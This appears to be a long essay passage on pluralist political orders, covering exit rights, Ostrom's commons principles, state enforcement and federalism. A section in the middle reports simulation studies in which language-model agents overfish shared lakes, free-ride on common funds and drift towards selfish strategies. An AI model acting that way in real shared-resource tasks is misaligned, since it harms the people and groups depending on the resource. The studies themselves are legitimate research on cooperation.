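Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) ends with a "framework for utopia", in which people start whatever communities they like, recruit whoever will come, and leave when dissatisfied. Nobody may impose a vision of the good life on outsiders, though a community may bind its own members by rules that a state could not justly impose on everyone. The communities exist under a minimal state, which Nozick thought could arise out of anarchy without violating anybody's rights (Ratnapala 2005, *Cultural Diversity and Liberal Society*). The state keeps communities from invading one another and settles the conflicts they can't settle themselves. Nozick saw that freedom of movement would also need enforcement, because some communities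 would try to restrict it.

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas gives central government a smaller role. He describes a free society as a set of competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy, with communities as islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Each community may be as illiberal as it likes. According to Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*, Kukathas calls leaving "the individual's only fundamental right", which holds even if the community doesn't recognise it. The state may not otherwise interfere in a community's internal affairs.

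Kukathas is less clear about who would enforce the right to leave. He describes communities associated "under laws", which suggests courts and police, but he doesn't want superior authorities. *The Inviolable Conscience* (Mises Review, 2005) says he clearly sympathises with some kinds of anarchism but doesn't rule out every role for the state. Without a state, people could leave only if neighbouring communities were willing to take them in and strong enough to resist the community that wanted them back.

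The most explicit design is a thought experiment by Scott Alexander, the writer of the blog Slate Star Codex. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a wizard opens a new chain of islands and gives a ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. He then sets up a united government, UniGov, and every community contributes to its army, which stops invasions and pollution that threatens other islands. UniGov keeps an embassy in each community, and anyone who asks there to leave gets a free ticket out. If the community tries to stop someone from leaving or threatens her family, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field".

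Alexander likens UniGov to a night-watchman state that does little beyond keeping the peace, raising children and evening out taxes. Yet it has an army, taxes, inspectors and embassies on every island, and it would need to monitor families closely to know when one had threatened a daughter. It is therefore a strong central enforcer, and the communities differ as much as they do because of that strength.

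Someone then has to restrain the guarantor. An islander who dislikes her community can move to another one, but she can't easily escape UniGov by moving within its territory, so the threat of leaving doesn't restrain it. Alexander imagines that the islanders are all extraordinarily patriotic about UniGov. Nozick said he had nothing to add to the existing literature on checks and balances. Neither shows why the central body would keep to its limited task.

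The US national government has done the opposite. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required federal officials to help return people who had escaped from slavery, even if they had reached states that had abolished it and found communities that would take them.

### Children, debts, information and newcomers

Children are the hardest case for any order that rests on consent, since they never agreed to join. Alexander gives this problem more attention than any other part of his scheme. UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and every child has to attend a class where a UniGov representative teaches them about the other communities and how to reach an embassy. Nozick also thought children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but he saw that their parents might have founded a community precisely to shield them from that knowledge, and he didn't resolve the conflict.

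Because he is committed to toleration, Kukathas leaves most of this to the community. In a generally friendly review, *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021), Norton disagrees. He thinks exit has to be a real option, so everyone must have an education and some other way to make a living. If parents refuse their child essential medical care, he wants the state to step in and "exit the child". Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) describes a similar condition in the work of the philosopher Michael Otsuka. For Otsuka, even a society of religious fundamentalists is legitimate if its founders had a viable alternative, but parents owe it to their children to keep exit possible for them too.

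Debts raise the question of what people must pay or give up to leave a community. Nozick held that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, so an adult in his framework could apparently sign away the right to leave. Kukathas, by contrast, calls that right inalienable. Crooked Timber points out that legal systems already limit the consequences of contracts. Bankruptcy law, for example, lets people escape debts they freely took on. Without such protection, a community could keep its members from leaving by lending them money on arrival.

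Communal property is a harder case. The Hutterites are Christian farmers who own their land in common, and in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) two men expelled from their colony sued for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada refused, deferring to the group's religious autonomy. Anyone who leaves such a colony after thirty years of work may therefore start again with almost nothing. Ruling for the men would have made leaving easier for later dissenters, but a colony that must pay a share to everyone who leaves no longer really owns its land in common. Kukathas's principle seems to favour the court, since he holds that members have no claims against the community except those it grants them and those that follow from the right to leave.

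Alexander worries about the opposite abuse, in which parents move to an island with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave as soon as their children graduate. He proposes making such leavers pay extra tax in their new homes. He notices that this could force a lesbian who fled a Christian island to subsidise it, and suggests sending the money to UniGov instead. Even so, the tax makes leaving more expensive, and somebody has to judge which leavers acted in bad faith.

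Communities can also make leaving harder by cooperating with one another. Slate Star Codex, in another post, describes how Amish congregations handle a member who breaks the rules and tries to move. If one congregation accepts a person whom another is shunning, the second shuns everyone in the first. Members in good standing can still switch fairly easily, but a wrongdoer can't escape punishment by moving. This enforces the rules without a central body, but the congregation that does the shunning also decides who counts as a wrongdoer, and it may include people who complained.

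In Alexander's scheme, each community decides how much outside information it receives, and no one may broadcast to it or import televisions against its will. The compulsory class taught by UniGov is the exception, but it may be a weak one. A community that controls everything else its children hear can prepare them to resist the UniGov teacher, as it would any other temptation. The alternative is to override the community's control of information, which was one of the reasons to found it.

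Finally, the right to leave means little unless another community will take you. All three designs let communities refuse newcomers, because freedom of association includes the freedom to exclude. Only Alexander's design provides a fallback. Its UniGov rules a capital city that must admit anyone who asks, and it offers a ship to those who can gather enough support to found a community on empty land. Without the capital and the empty land, people who want to leave might find that no community will accept them.

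Alexander himself doubts that exit would do much in the present world. Americans can already move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but he sees few moving for political reasons. People have houses, jobs, friends and families where they are. He concludes that Archipelago is mainly a standard for comparison, and puts more hope in subcultures and online groups, which people can join without moving house and leave more easily. But an online group doesn't control anyone's land, wages or physical safety, so its members still live under a government that does.

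### People who can't use the right

The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin challenged the reliance on the right to leave in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). A formal right to leave means that nobody may stop you. Okin wanted a realistic right, which also requires the ability to go. In many traditional communities, girls receive less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up believing that a good woman obeys. They reach adulthood with less money, fewer skills and less confidence that they could live elsewhere, so the people with the strongest reasons to leave are often the least able to.

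Okin's earlier work on marriage drew on Hirschman to argue that the spouse who would lose more from a separation has less say while the marriage lasts. By the same reasoning, people who could easily leave a community would have more say in it than people who couldn't.

The model of rulers and members supports her argument. In it, a ruler of seven people gains 1.96 by exploiting a member. If the member is certain to leave, the ruler loses 2.26, which is more than the gain. If the member has only a one-in-four chance of leaving, the expected loss falls to 0.57, and the ruler comes out ahead by exploiting them. A ruler who can tell members apart will treat the mobile ones well and exploit the trapped ones, so a community could lose residents at a healthy rate while treating some of its members very badly.

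Fagan uses Sawitri Saharso's research on married Hindu women in the Netherlands to describe a case where a formal right to leave isn't enough. Dutch law lets these women divorce like anyone else. But those with abusive husbands were usually raised to believe that a wife must obey unconditionally, and their religious community forbids divorce and remarriage. Their parents' families often won't take them back because of the shame. A woman who leaves may lose her whole community, and with it the role that gives her a sense of who she is. Fagan distinguishes this loss of identity from outright bans and threats of banishment. The law can't easily replace a lost sense of self the way it can strike down a ban.

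Kukathas would not accept that such a woman lacks freedom. According to Fagan, he holds that people are free if they may act on their preferences, whatever those preferences are and however they formed. He also doubts that everyone is better off questioning their way of life. His example, which Norton retells, is a Muslim fisherman in Malaysia who knows little of the world beyond his village but has a family, friends, a craft he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. An official who insisted on teaching him to examine his beliefs might not benefit him. Kukathas adds that states have a poor record when they try to reform minorities.

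This reply works better for the fisherman, who is content, than for the abused wife, who may want to leave but be unable to face the consequences. Norton accepts that history is a reason for caution but denies that it shows intervention is never justified. *Living According to Conscience* raises the same objection while sharing Kukathas's aim of protecting freedom of conscience. It argues that a mere right not to be coerced when leaving is not enough to secure that freedom.

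Another reply is that Okin underestimates what women do from inside a community. Parekh makes this point in *Varied Moral World*, which responds to an earlier essay of hers, but it applies here too. He describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear the headscarf partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys at school how they wished to be treated. In Hirschman's terms they were using voice, which a policy focused on helping them leave would have overlooked. Parekh also thinks it impractical and dangerous to require minorities to reform before receiving group rights. His example shows that some girls have more influence than outsiders suppose, but it is weak evidence about girls who have none.

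Fagan concedes that many people leave oppressive communities and build good lives elsewhere, but he rejects Kukathas's claim that the right to leave is sufficient. In a later article, *The challenge of cultural diversity* (2018), he still calls the right's value limited but thinks it may help to ease tensions between British politics, liberal theory and human rights law.

Okin's realistic right of exit would need a far more intrusive guarantor than Kukathas's formal one. The guarantor would have to make sure that girls stay in school and know what life is like elsewhere, and that women who leave have somewhere to live. It would have to go into communities that may have formed to keep such officials out, and decide which of their customs make people unable to leave. The better it does this, the less communities can differ in how they bring up children, which is the difference that matters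 most to many of them.

Protecting people's ability to leave is hard even for a powerful state, as a 2008 raid in Texas shows. Officials removed more than 400 children from a polygamous sect's ranch after allegations of forced under-age marriage. Some of the women insisted they lived there by choice. Within two months, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the state had not justified taking all the children, and they were returned. In 2011, a jury convicted the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, of sexually assaulting two girls, partly on evidence police found at the ranch.

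## How users govern a shared resource, and what the state does behind them

The right to leave does little for people who live off something that can't move. Farmers on one canal, or crews on one fishing ground, have to deal with each other where they are. They share a common-pool resource, which is hard to fence off and is depleted by each use. Some groups have managed such resources for centuries under rules they wrote themselves, and supporters of polycentric governance often cite them as proof that people can cooperate without a central enforcer. Most of these groups also had a government in the background, and its role matters a good deal.

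### The herders' problem

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds an animal gets the whole benefit but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons.

In "Reflections on the Commons", the first chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom (1990) models overgrazing as a game between two herders. If both hold back, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder earns more by overgrazing whatever the other does, so both overgraze and earn nothing.

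Many readers of Hardin concluded that somebody outside the group has to impose a solution. Some wanted government control and others private plots. Ostrom thought both camps wrongly treated the herders like the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, who can't change the rules of their game, whereas real herders can often talk, make agreements and monitor each other.

Her book also shows how accurate a government regulator's information needs to be. Suppose the regulator fines overgrazers 2. If it never makes a mistake, a herder whose neighbour holds back earns 9 instead of 11 by overgrazing, so holding back, which earns 10, is the better choice. Now suppose it fines a guilty herder with probability y and an innocent one with probability 1 − y. Next to a neighbour who holds back, a herder earns an average of 10 − 2(1 − y) by holding back and 11 − 2y by overgrazing. Holding back is at least as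 good only if y is 0.75 or more, and the threshold is the same if the neighbour overgrazes. If the regulator is right 70% of the time, both herders still overgraze, and each loses an average of 1.4 to fines.

The people using a resource are often better informed than any official. Ostrom's example is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers fought over the best spots in the early 1970s, sometimes violently. The local cooperative spent more than a decade experimenting with a new system for sharing them. Each September the licensed fishers list every usable site, spaced so that the nets at one don't block the fish heading for the next, and draw lots for a starting place. Every boat then follows the migrating fish, moving one site east each day until January and one site west each day until May. This gives everyone the same number of days at the good sites.

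The rotation also leads the fishers to do the monitoring themselves. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will be there early and will notice anybody who has taken it. Other fishers back him up because they will want the same support when their own turn comes. Few breaches occurred, and the fishers settled them in the local coffeehouse.

The Turkish state still had a role. National legislation gave such cooperatives jurisdiction over local arrangements, the fishers deposited their signed list with the mayor and the gendarme every year, and only licensed fishers could take part. Officials helped to make the system legitimate, though in Ostrom's view they could not have designed it without putting full-time staff on the water for a long period.

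### Eight principles and a water court

Ostrom compared resource systems that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and drew out eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. She called them design principles:

1. The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group entitled to use it.
2. Rules on who takes what, and who contributes what, fit local conditions.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them.
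4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and they are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions start small and grow with repeated or serious breaches.
6. Users can settle disputes cheaply and close to home.
7. Government authorities don't challenge the users' right to organise.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, users organise in layers, with small groups nested inside bigger ones.

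Anthony and Campbell (2011), in *States, social capital and cooperation*, call these conditions necessary for success, but in 1990 Ostrom was not yet willing to say that a lasting institution must have all of them.

The irrigation system around Valencia in Spain shows how the parts work together. Several canals draw water from the river Turia, and the right to water belongs to particular plots of land. In dry periods, farmers along a canal take water in a fixed order. On his turn, a farmer may take what his crops need as long as he doesn't waste it, and if he misses his turn, he waits for the next round. The next farmer in line is waiting for the water, so he has good reason to notice if the man ahead of him takes too long. The farmers of each canal also elect an official called a syndic and employ guards to patrol the ditches.

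Disputes go to the Water Court, whose judges are the syndics of the canals. It meets every Thursday outside a door of Valencia cathedral. The farmers speak for themselves, without lawyers or written pleadings. The syndics decide on the spot, without the syndic of the canal concerned. The penalty comes from the canal's own rules. Fifteenth-century records from neighbouring Castellón suggest that officials usually imposed fines well below the maximum.

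A small fine can be enough here because its main purpose is to show everyone that somebody is watching. Most farmers will wait their turn if they believe the others are waiting too. A heavy fine for a first offence, perhaps in a desperate week, might turn a usually cooperative neighbour against the system.

These farmers decide who belongs, judge disputes and punish breaches themselves, which are three of an enforcer's six jobs. But they have always done so under a state. The kings of Aragon confirmed their rights to the canals after conquering Valencia in the thirteenth century. Spain's 1978 constitution allows for customary courts, and a 1985 statute recognises theirs by name. Because they live under a state, the farmers don't have to raise an army to keep a neighbouring town from diverting the river.

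### Talk, fines and 91 studies

Case studies can't easily separate the effects of talking from those of punishment, since farmers who share a canal do both. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) separated them in the laboratory in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are but words. In groups of eight, each person divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool whose return fell as the group put more into it. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine another member, and some could do both. Promises made in discussion were not binding.

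These results are for participants who had many tokens and were therefore strongly tempted to overuse the pool. The figures are shares of the maximum a group could earn from the pool.

| Condition | Share of possible earnings | After paying fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| Fines without talk | 37% | 9% |
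| One discussion, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, with fines the group chose to adopt | 93% | 90% |

Groups that could only talk did much better than standard theory predicted, since a selfish player should ignore a promise that nobody can enforce. Groups that could only fine did worse than groups with no institutions, because members spent so much on punishing one another. Groups that discussed the problem and chose to have fines did best, and they hardly needed to use them. Groups that had the same choice and turned fines down reached only 56%. Some of that gap may arise because groups that vote for fines are more cooperative to begin with.

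Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, describes a major thesis of this research as the idea that non-binding talk may be enough to manage a commons efficiently without an outside regulator. The 73% of possible earnings that groups reached with repeated discussion gives that idea some support, but a real fishery may not survive the overuse that lost them the rest.

The experiment's "internal sword" was only partly internal. Participants decided whom to fine, but the experimenters deducted the money. Nobody could refuse to pay, hide their tokens or threaten the person who had fined them. The result shows that people can use a power to punish well, provided that someone else enforces the punishment.

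In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies from outside the laboratory that bore on the design principles, and found the principles well supported. They also split three of them in two. They separated clear boundaries around the group from clear boundaries around the resource, since a group may have one without the other. They separated rules that suit local conditions from rules that match what people contribute to what they take, and monitoring the users from monitoring the state of the resource.

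The review is the best evidence that Ostrom's pattern holds beyond her original cases, but it has limits. Researchers write up commons that interest them, and a study can usually show only that successful groups have a certain feature, not that the feature caused their success. A group that already gets on well may find it easy to set up monitoring, for example, so the monitoring may be partly a result of success.

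### Fisheries run by AI agents

If AI agents come to manage resources for people, or to bargain over them, it matters whether they can do what the Alanya fishers did. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests this in a simulation called GovSim. Five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, the program reveals the catches, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

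Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 53.3% of its runs, and most models never did. Groups that could talk overused the resource 21% less than groups that could not. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell to 33.3%, though in some runs the original four persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches. A later replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced most of these results and extended the tests to newer models.

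The models of 2024 are long out of date, but stronger models have not simply solved the problem. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted an experiment in which people began each round by choosing between two groups. Both groups had a common fund, but only one let members pay to reward or punish each other. The human participants at first preferred the group without sanctions, but over time most moved to the one with them.

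In the version with AI, seven agents received 20 tokens each round, and the common fund multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out equally. When all seven belonged to the fund, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B, an older kind of model that answers without a long reasoning stage, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as the human participants. Agents running on o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4, and about 69% of their choices counted as free-riding. Unlike people, models of the older kind nearly always rewarded contributors rather than punishing free-riders.

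Agents in this test couldn't talk, and the program changed their visible names every round, so no agent could build a reputation. Reasoning may simply have made models better at identifying selfishness as the advantageous choice under those rules. *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning switched on, so reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

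Anonymity and large numbers together make cooperation even harder. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for either a selfish or a public-spirited user. In their version of the commons, each agent takes either half or all of its equal share of the stock. If every agent takes its full share, the resource disappears in one round. One agent's restraint leaves an eighth of the stock in a group of four, but only 1/128 in a group of 64. When simulated users copied the choices of those who earned more, larger groups drifted towards selfish strategies and poor results. Each agent saw only how many others had held back, not which ones, so none could single out an overuser as the next boat's crew does at Alanya.

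Institutions help a good deal. *Restitution Over Deterrence* reports that a single greedy outsider emptied a shared fishery within two or three rounds, and that social pressure generally failed to prevent it. Two recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider by talking. A majority vote that immediately returned the offender's catch to the pool worked across four families of models, improving results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch later worked less well. This makes sense if the fish can breed as soon as they are returned, whereas expelling the offender leaves the fishery depleted.

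*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports that leadership also helped. In groups of eight, four agents with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive stood for election each cycle, and the other four voted. The winner set an agenda but couldn't force anyone to follow it. Across three models, groups with elected leaders lasted 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. With GPT-4o, leaderless groups survived 1.9 cycles out of six, and groups with elections survived 4.5. Groups with a permanent leader told to care about the group lasted 5.8 cycles, while those with a permanent competitive leader collapsed after 1.1. Elections seem to help groups avoid the worst leader rather than find the best one. Part of the gain may come from adding agents told to care about others, since the leaderless groups had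 none.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (Rehm, 2026) is the closest test of self-government. The agents write their own laws as short computer programs, which can cap catches, levy penalties, move savings around or expel members. The system tests each proposal on a copy of the world, the agents vote, and a law that passes runs automatically in every later round. Each of the five agents needs seven fish a round and starves without them. Rehm tested eight models from four companies on three versions of the lake, and counted a run as a success if the fishery lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved.

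| Lake | Catch it can sustain | Needed by five agents | Success without lawmaking | Success with lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declining to slightly too little | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Declining to far too little | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain on the plentiful lake is promising, but it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The poorest lake can feed four agents, so the group could survive by expelling one member, which still counted as success in Rehm's measure, or by living on savings. Laws that visibly expelled a named member made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of those passed. In a controlled replay, the same law won 8% of votes when the preview named the victim and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Showing the voters the full code didn't close the gap.

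When Rehm gave the agents a common treasury of 100 units at the start, success on the poorest lake rose to 27.5%, and all five members stayed in ten of the eleven successful runs. Letting the agents reason at length gave the same success rate, but every success came from reducing the membership. When one agent could pass laws alone, the success rate was only 15%. Rehm's models are mostly small or mid-range, so stronger agents may do better. But voting on whom to remove is unlikely to be easy for anyone, and a community with reserves can avoid that vote.

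All of these simulations had a reliable enforcer that the agents didn't have to fund or fear. A program returned the confiscated fish, applied the laws and counted the votes correctly. Farmers in a dry year, or communities with armies, can't assume that the rules they choose will be enforced this reliably.

### The court behind the California basins

Ostrom's best-known American case, the groundwater basins of Los Angeles, shows what it takes to provide such an enforcer. Cities and companies pumped water faster than rain could replace it, and seawater had begun to seep in near the coast. The users eventually agreed to limit pumping. Anthony and Campbell, using Ostrom's own phrase, write that they did so "in the shadow of the court".

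Mansbridge (2014), in *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, argues that Ostrom never opposed state action and often thought it necessary. She identifies four ways a state can help local users. It can threaten to impose a solution if they fail to agree, give them relatively neutral information, provide an arena where they can negotiate enforceable agreements cheaply, and help them monitor compliance and punish breaches. All four appear in the history of the Raymond Basin, under Pasadena.

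- The threat: in 1937 Pasadena sued the city of Alhambra and about 30 other pumpers. California's water law was so uncertain that any of them might have lost most of its rights, and a judge's ruling would have bound them all.
- The information: the pumpers disagreed about how much water the basin could safely yield, and each had a reason to prefer a convenient estimate. The court appointed a state water agency to study the basin, and its report gave everyone the same figures to bargain over.
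- The arena: with the report in hand, nearly all the pumpers settled. They agreed to cut their pumping by about a third, each in proportion to its past use. The judge turned the settlement into a court order in 1944 and applied it to the one company that had refused to sign. That company appealed, and the state's supreme court upheld the order in 1949.
- The monitoring: the court appointed a watermaster, at first the state agency itself, to check how much each party pumped and report on it every year. Since every pumper could read the others' figures, cheating was hard to hide, and anyone who found it could go back to court.

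The pumpers chose the formula for sharing the cuts, paid much of the cost and later set up a district to buy imported water and replenish the groundwater with it. But the state legislature had to pass a law before such a district could tax pumping, and the state made the pumpers' agreement binding on everyone.

That last step was so important because, in the herders' example, a user who refuses to hold back while all the others do earns 11 instead of 10. One successful refusal is enough to make the others wonder why they should hold back. A lawsuit that costs a refuser more than 1 removes the advantage, and once the users know this, most will sign without resisting.

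A court isn't enough, though. Pumpers in the Mojave desert, under the same state law and courts, also tried to limit their use, but their attempt at a court settlement in the 1960s and 1970s collapsed and the overuse continued for years. Their territory was much larger, and they had more varied interests and less experience of working together. The state's help made a difference where users were already able to organise.

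Mansbridge's list is close to one that Ostrom drew up in 2000. Viallon and Nahrath report in *How do the commons meet the state* that Ostrom's list includes accurate information, arenas for discovery and conflict resolution, and support for local monitoring and sanctions. Mansbridge's main addition is the threat, which is the hardest of the four for anyone but a government to supply. A university can publish neutral data and a respected mediator can host the talks, but neither can compel a company that leaves them.

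### Governments that wrecked working commons

A state strong enough to support a commons can also destroy one. When Nepal nationalised its forests in 1957, many villages that had limited their own cutting lost the authority to keep others out, and the government had too few guards to replace them. Those forests became, in effect, open to everybody. From the late 1970s Nepal began handing forests back to their users, with much better results in many places.

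In Bali, rice farmers had long coordinated their planting and fallow periods through a network of water temples. In the 1970s the government pressed them to plant new varieties of rice as often as possible. The old schedule had left large areas fallow at the same time, which starved the pests, and once farmers gave it up, the pests multiplied. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing later showed how coordination through the temples had solved a problem the planners hadn't known about.

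Governments can also do harm by standing aside. Anthony and Campbell list fisheries in Turkey, Sri Lanka and Nova Scotia, and irrigation in Sri Lanka, where collective management failed because the state wouldn't enforce agreements that local users had made. If officials license newcomers whom the local rules exclude, or refuse to act against them, the users' agreement has little effect. In the Sri Lankan irrigation case, the state then helped by sending organisers into the villages to get farmers talking about their water problems, and the farmers gradually came to trust each other enough to build new institutions.

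Ostrom's design principles assume an authority outside the group of users. The seventh, for example, is that governments should not interfere, which presupposes that a government exists. Readers often remember only the Nepalese half of this story and see Ostrom as favoring life without the state. In a 2019 article on misperceptions of *Governing the Commons*, Ashutosh Sarker and William Blomquist, who had himself studied the California basins, point out that the book pays close attention to relations between users and outside authorities, and that many of the works citing it leave this out. Their correction matters for plans that cite Ostrom in support of a world without an enforcer.

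Local users can still do much of the governing themselves. Swiss villages wrote rules for their alpine meadows in the fifteenth century, when no government could have managed the meadows for them. Viallon and Nahrath describe Swiss hunting associations that manage wildlife more effectively than the permit systems or state management used in other cantons, and commoners' organisations that were strong enough to resist national forest policy for decades. The state's contribution is often limited to recognising users' rights and acting as a last resort.

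### The shadow of hierarchy

When a higher authority could impose a solution if voluntary bargaining failed, that last resort affects the bargaining itself. Political scientists call this effect the shadow of hierarchy. Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl examined it in 2008 in relation to the growing use of self-regulation and other alternatives to ordinary legislation. In the typical case, legislators threaten an industry with a law it would dislike unless it changes its behaviour. The industry then regulates itself, which looks like voluntary cooperation to an observer who sees only the result.

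Anthony and Campbell give two American examples. Dairy distributors formed associations to regulate the fat content of milk when farmers and consumers were furious at them for lying about it. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the nuclear industry set up its own safety bodies because it feared heavy federal regulation. The government did not need to act first in either case.

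The threat of a decision imposed by the state encourages bargaining only within limits. If the authority is too weak to carry out its threat, the parties can ignore it. If it is strong and eager to decide everything itself, they may stop bargaining and lobby it instead. The Californian cities were fortunate because they feared what a judge might do but had years to find something better.

It is also difficult to prove that the state's shadow caused an agreement, because a threat that works is never carried out and so leaves no trace. Viallon and Nahrath say that the shadow's effect on Swiss commons is still to be determined. Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse argued in 2010 that where the state is weak, other things can replace its shadow, such as pressure from foreign governments, strong local norms, or the parties' fear of a general collapse. This fear may be the most important substitute in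 a world of many powers. It works best when the collapse would hurt everyone soon and about equally, and badly when some expect to gain from it.

### Communities that share no resource

Unlike the users of a canal, the communities in a pluralist order might share no resource and might disagree about how people should live.

Communities can manage a shared resource together even if they despise each other's customs. The cities and private companies that pumped from the Raymond Basin had quite different aims, but they reached a settlement on water without having to agree on values, because each needed the basin to last. Anthony and Campbell note that Switzerland's political system developed partly to ease deep religious and linguistic divisions, and suggest that villagers may have modelled their grazing arrangements on it.

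Monitoring by neighbours is harder to rely on where they share no resource. At Alanya, a boat in the wrong place takes fish from a particular fisher, who has a reason to watch and complain. If one community keeps its daughters out of school, its neighbours lose nothing, so they have no practical reason to monitor it. Those who care for moral reasons will usually want the community to change its ways, and a pluralist order is supposed to prevent them from demanding that.

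Punishment is also harder to arrange. The users of a canal can cut off a farmer's water, and this threat works because he needs the canal more than they need him. A self-sufficient community doesn't depend on a shared supply that others could cut off. Its neighbours could refuse to trade with it, as medieval merchants did with traders who cheated, but this threat is weak if the community gains little from trade. AI might weaken it further if it allows a small community to make most of what it needs.

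The pumpers could also compromise by all cutting their use by a third, but two communities that disagree about whether a runaway teenager should go home have no quantity to divide. They can agree on a procedure for such cases, though each will suspect it of favouring the other's values.

A commons lasts partly by keeping people out, as Ostrom's first principle requires, whereas Tiebout sorting needs communities that accept newcomers. A group that governs its fishery well may still turn away a person fleeing from elsewhere. Viallon and Nahrath warn against idealising commons organisations, since neither membership nor access is open to all and members have unequal power.

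David Sloan Wilson, Ostrom and Cox argued in 2013 that the eight principles apply to almost any group whose members have to cooperate for a common purpose, including schools and neighbourhoods. This is plausible within a community, but it helps less with relations between communities unless they too have a common purpose. Such purposes could include protecting a shared atmosphere, keeping the peace, and making powerful AI systems safe, and Ostrom applied polycentric governance to climate change. For each purpose, communities could set up a separate body with its own members, monitors and penalties, as Californians did for water.

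That would still leave out two of the six jobs almost entirely. No canal association defends its members against invasion, and none has a reason to protect a stranger's right to leave another association. In Ostrom's cases the surrounding state did both, so we can't learn from those cases whether communities would do either job alone.

Mansbridge sees the gap most clearly at the international level, where there is no state. For problems such as global warming, she wants people to build overarching institutions that perform the state's four functions while keeping the local knowledge and commitment that make cooperation work. An international body would have to bind unwilling governments that have their own armies, whereas the Raymond Basin court had to bind one unwilling water company.

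## Federations whose members compete, and what holds them together

Governments that accept a common authority but keep the right to govern themselves usually form a federation. Its members can compete, much as towns do in Tiebout sorting, while a central government handles a few shared tasks, such as keeping the peace between them. In theory, this gives a pluralist order many centres and an enforcer with limited duties, but it is hard to keep the enforcer within those limits.

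Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford, made this problem the centre of his work on federalism. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995), he argues that thriving markets need a secure political foundation as well as a good economic system. A state needs police, courts and tax collectors to protect property and enforce contracts, but it can also use them to seize that property. Its promise not to do so is credible only if the state would lose by breaking it. Weingast thought a particular kind of federalism could make such promises credible.

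### Five conditions

He called it market-preserving federalism. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Market Preserving Federalism in the USA*, two of his five conditions describe any stable federation, and the other three make it good for markets:

1. At least two levels of government rule the same land and people, and each has a defined field in which it decides for itself.
2. Each government's independence is secure because the others find it worthwhile to respect it.
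3. The lower governments have the main responsibility for regulating their economies.
4. The members form a common market and can't block one another's goods, workers or capital.
5. The members face hard budgets, so nobody rescues a government that overspends.

An essay published by the Hoover Institution describes what happened in post-communist Russia, where the federation met almost none of these conditions.

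Moscow and the regions had no clearly separate tax powers, so they competed for revenue from the same sources, and the combined burden discouraged investment. The regions' powers weren't secure, because Moscow could change the rules after the fact. A region that grew richer could expect to lose part of the gain, so regional governments hid their revenue and resisted even policies that would have helped the whole country. Moscow also imposed uniform rules on very different regional economies, which left regional governments little room to try something better.

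Without a common market, a regional government can protect a favoured firm from competitors elsewhere. The firm survives even if the region's policies are bad, and officials never learn how much harm those policies do. Soft budgets have a similar effect. If Moscow covers the losses, officials can subsidise their friends or take bribes without running out of money. Hirschman's railway managers ignored departing customers because the state covered their losses too.

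Competition restrains a government only if that government can change its own policies, has to face rivals, and suffers when it loses to them.

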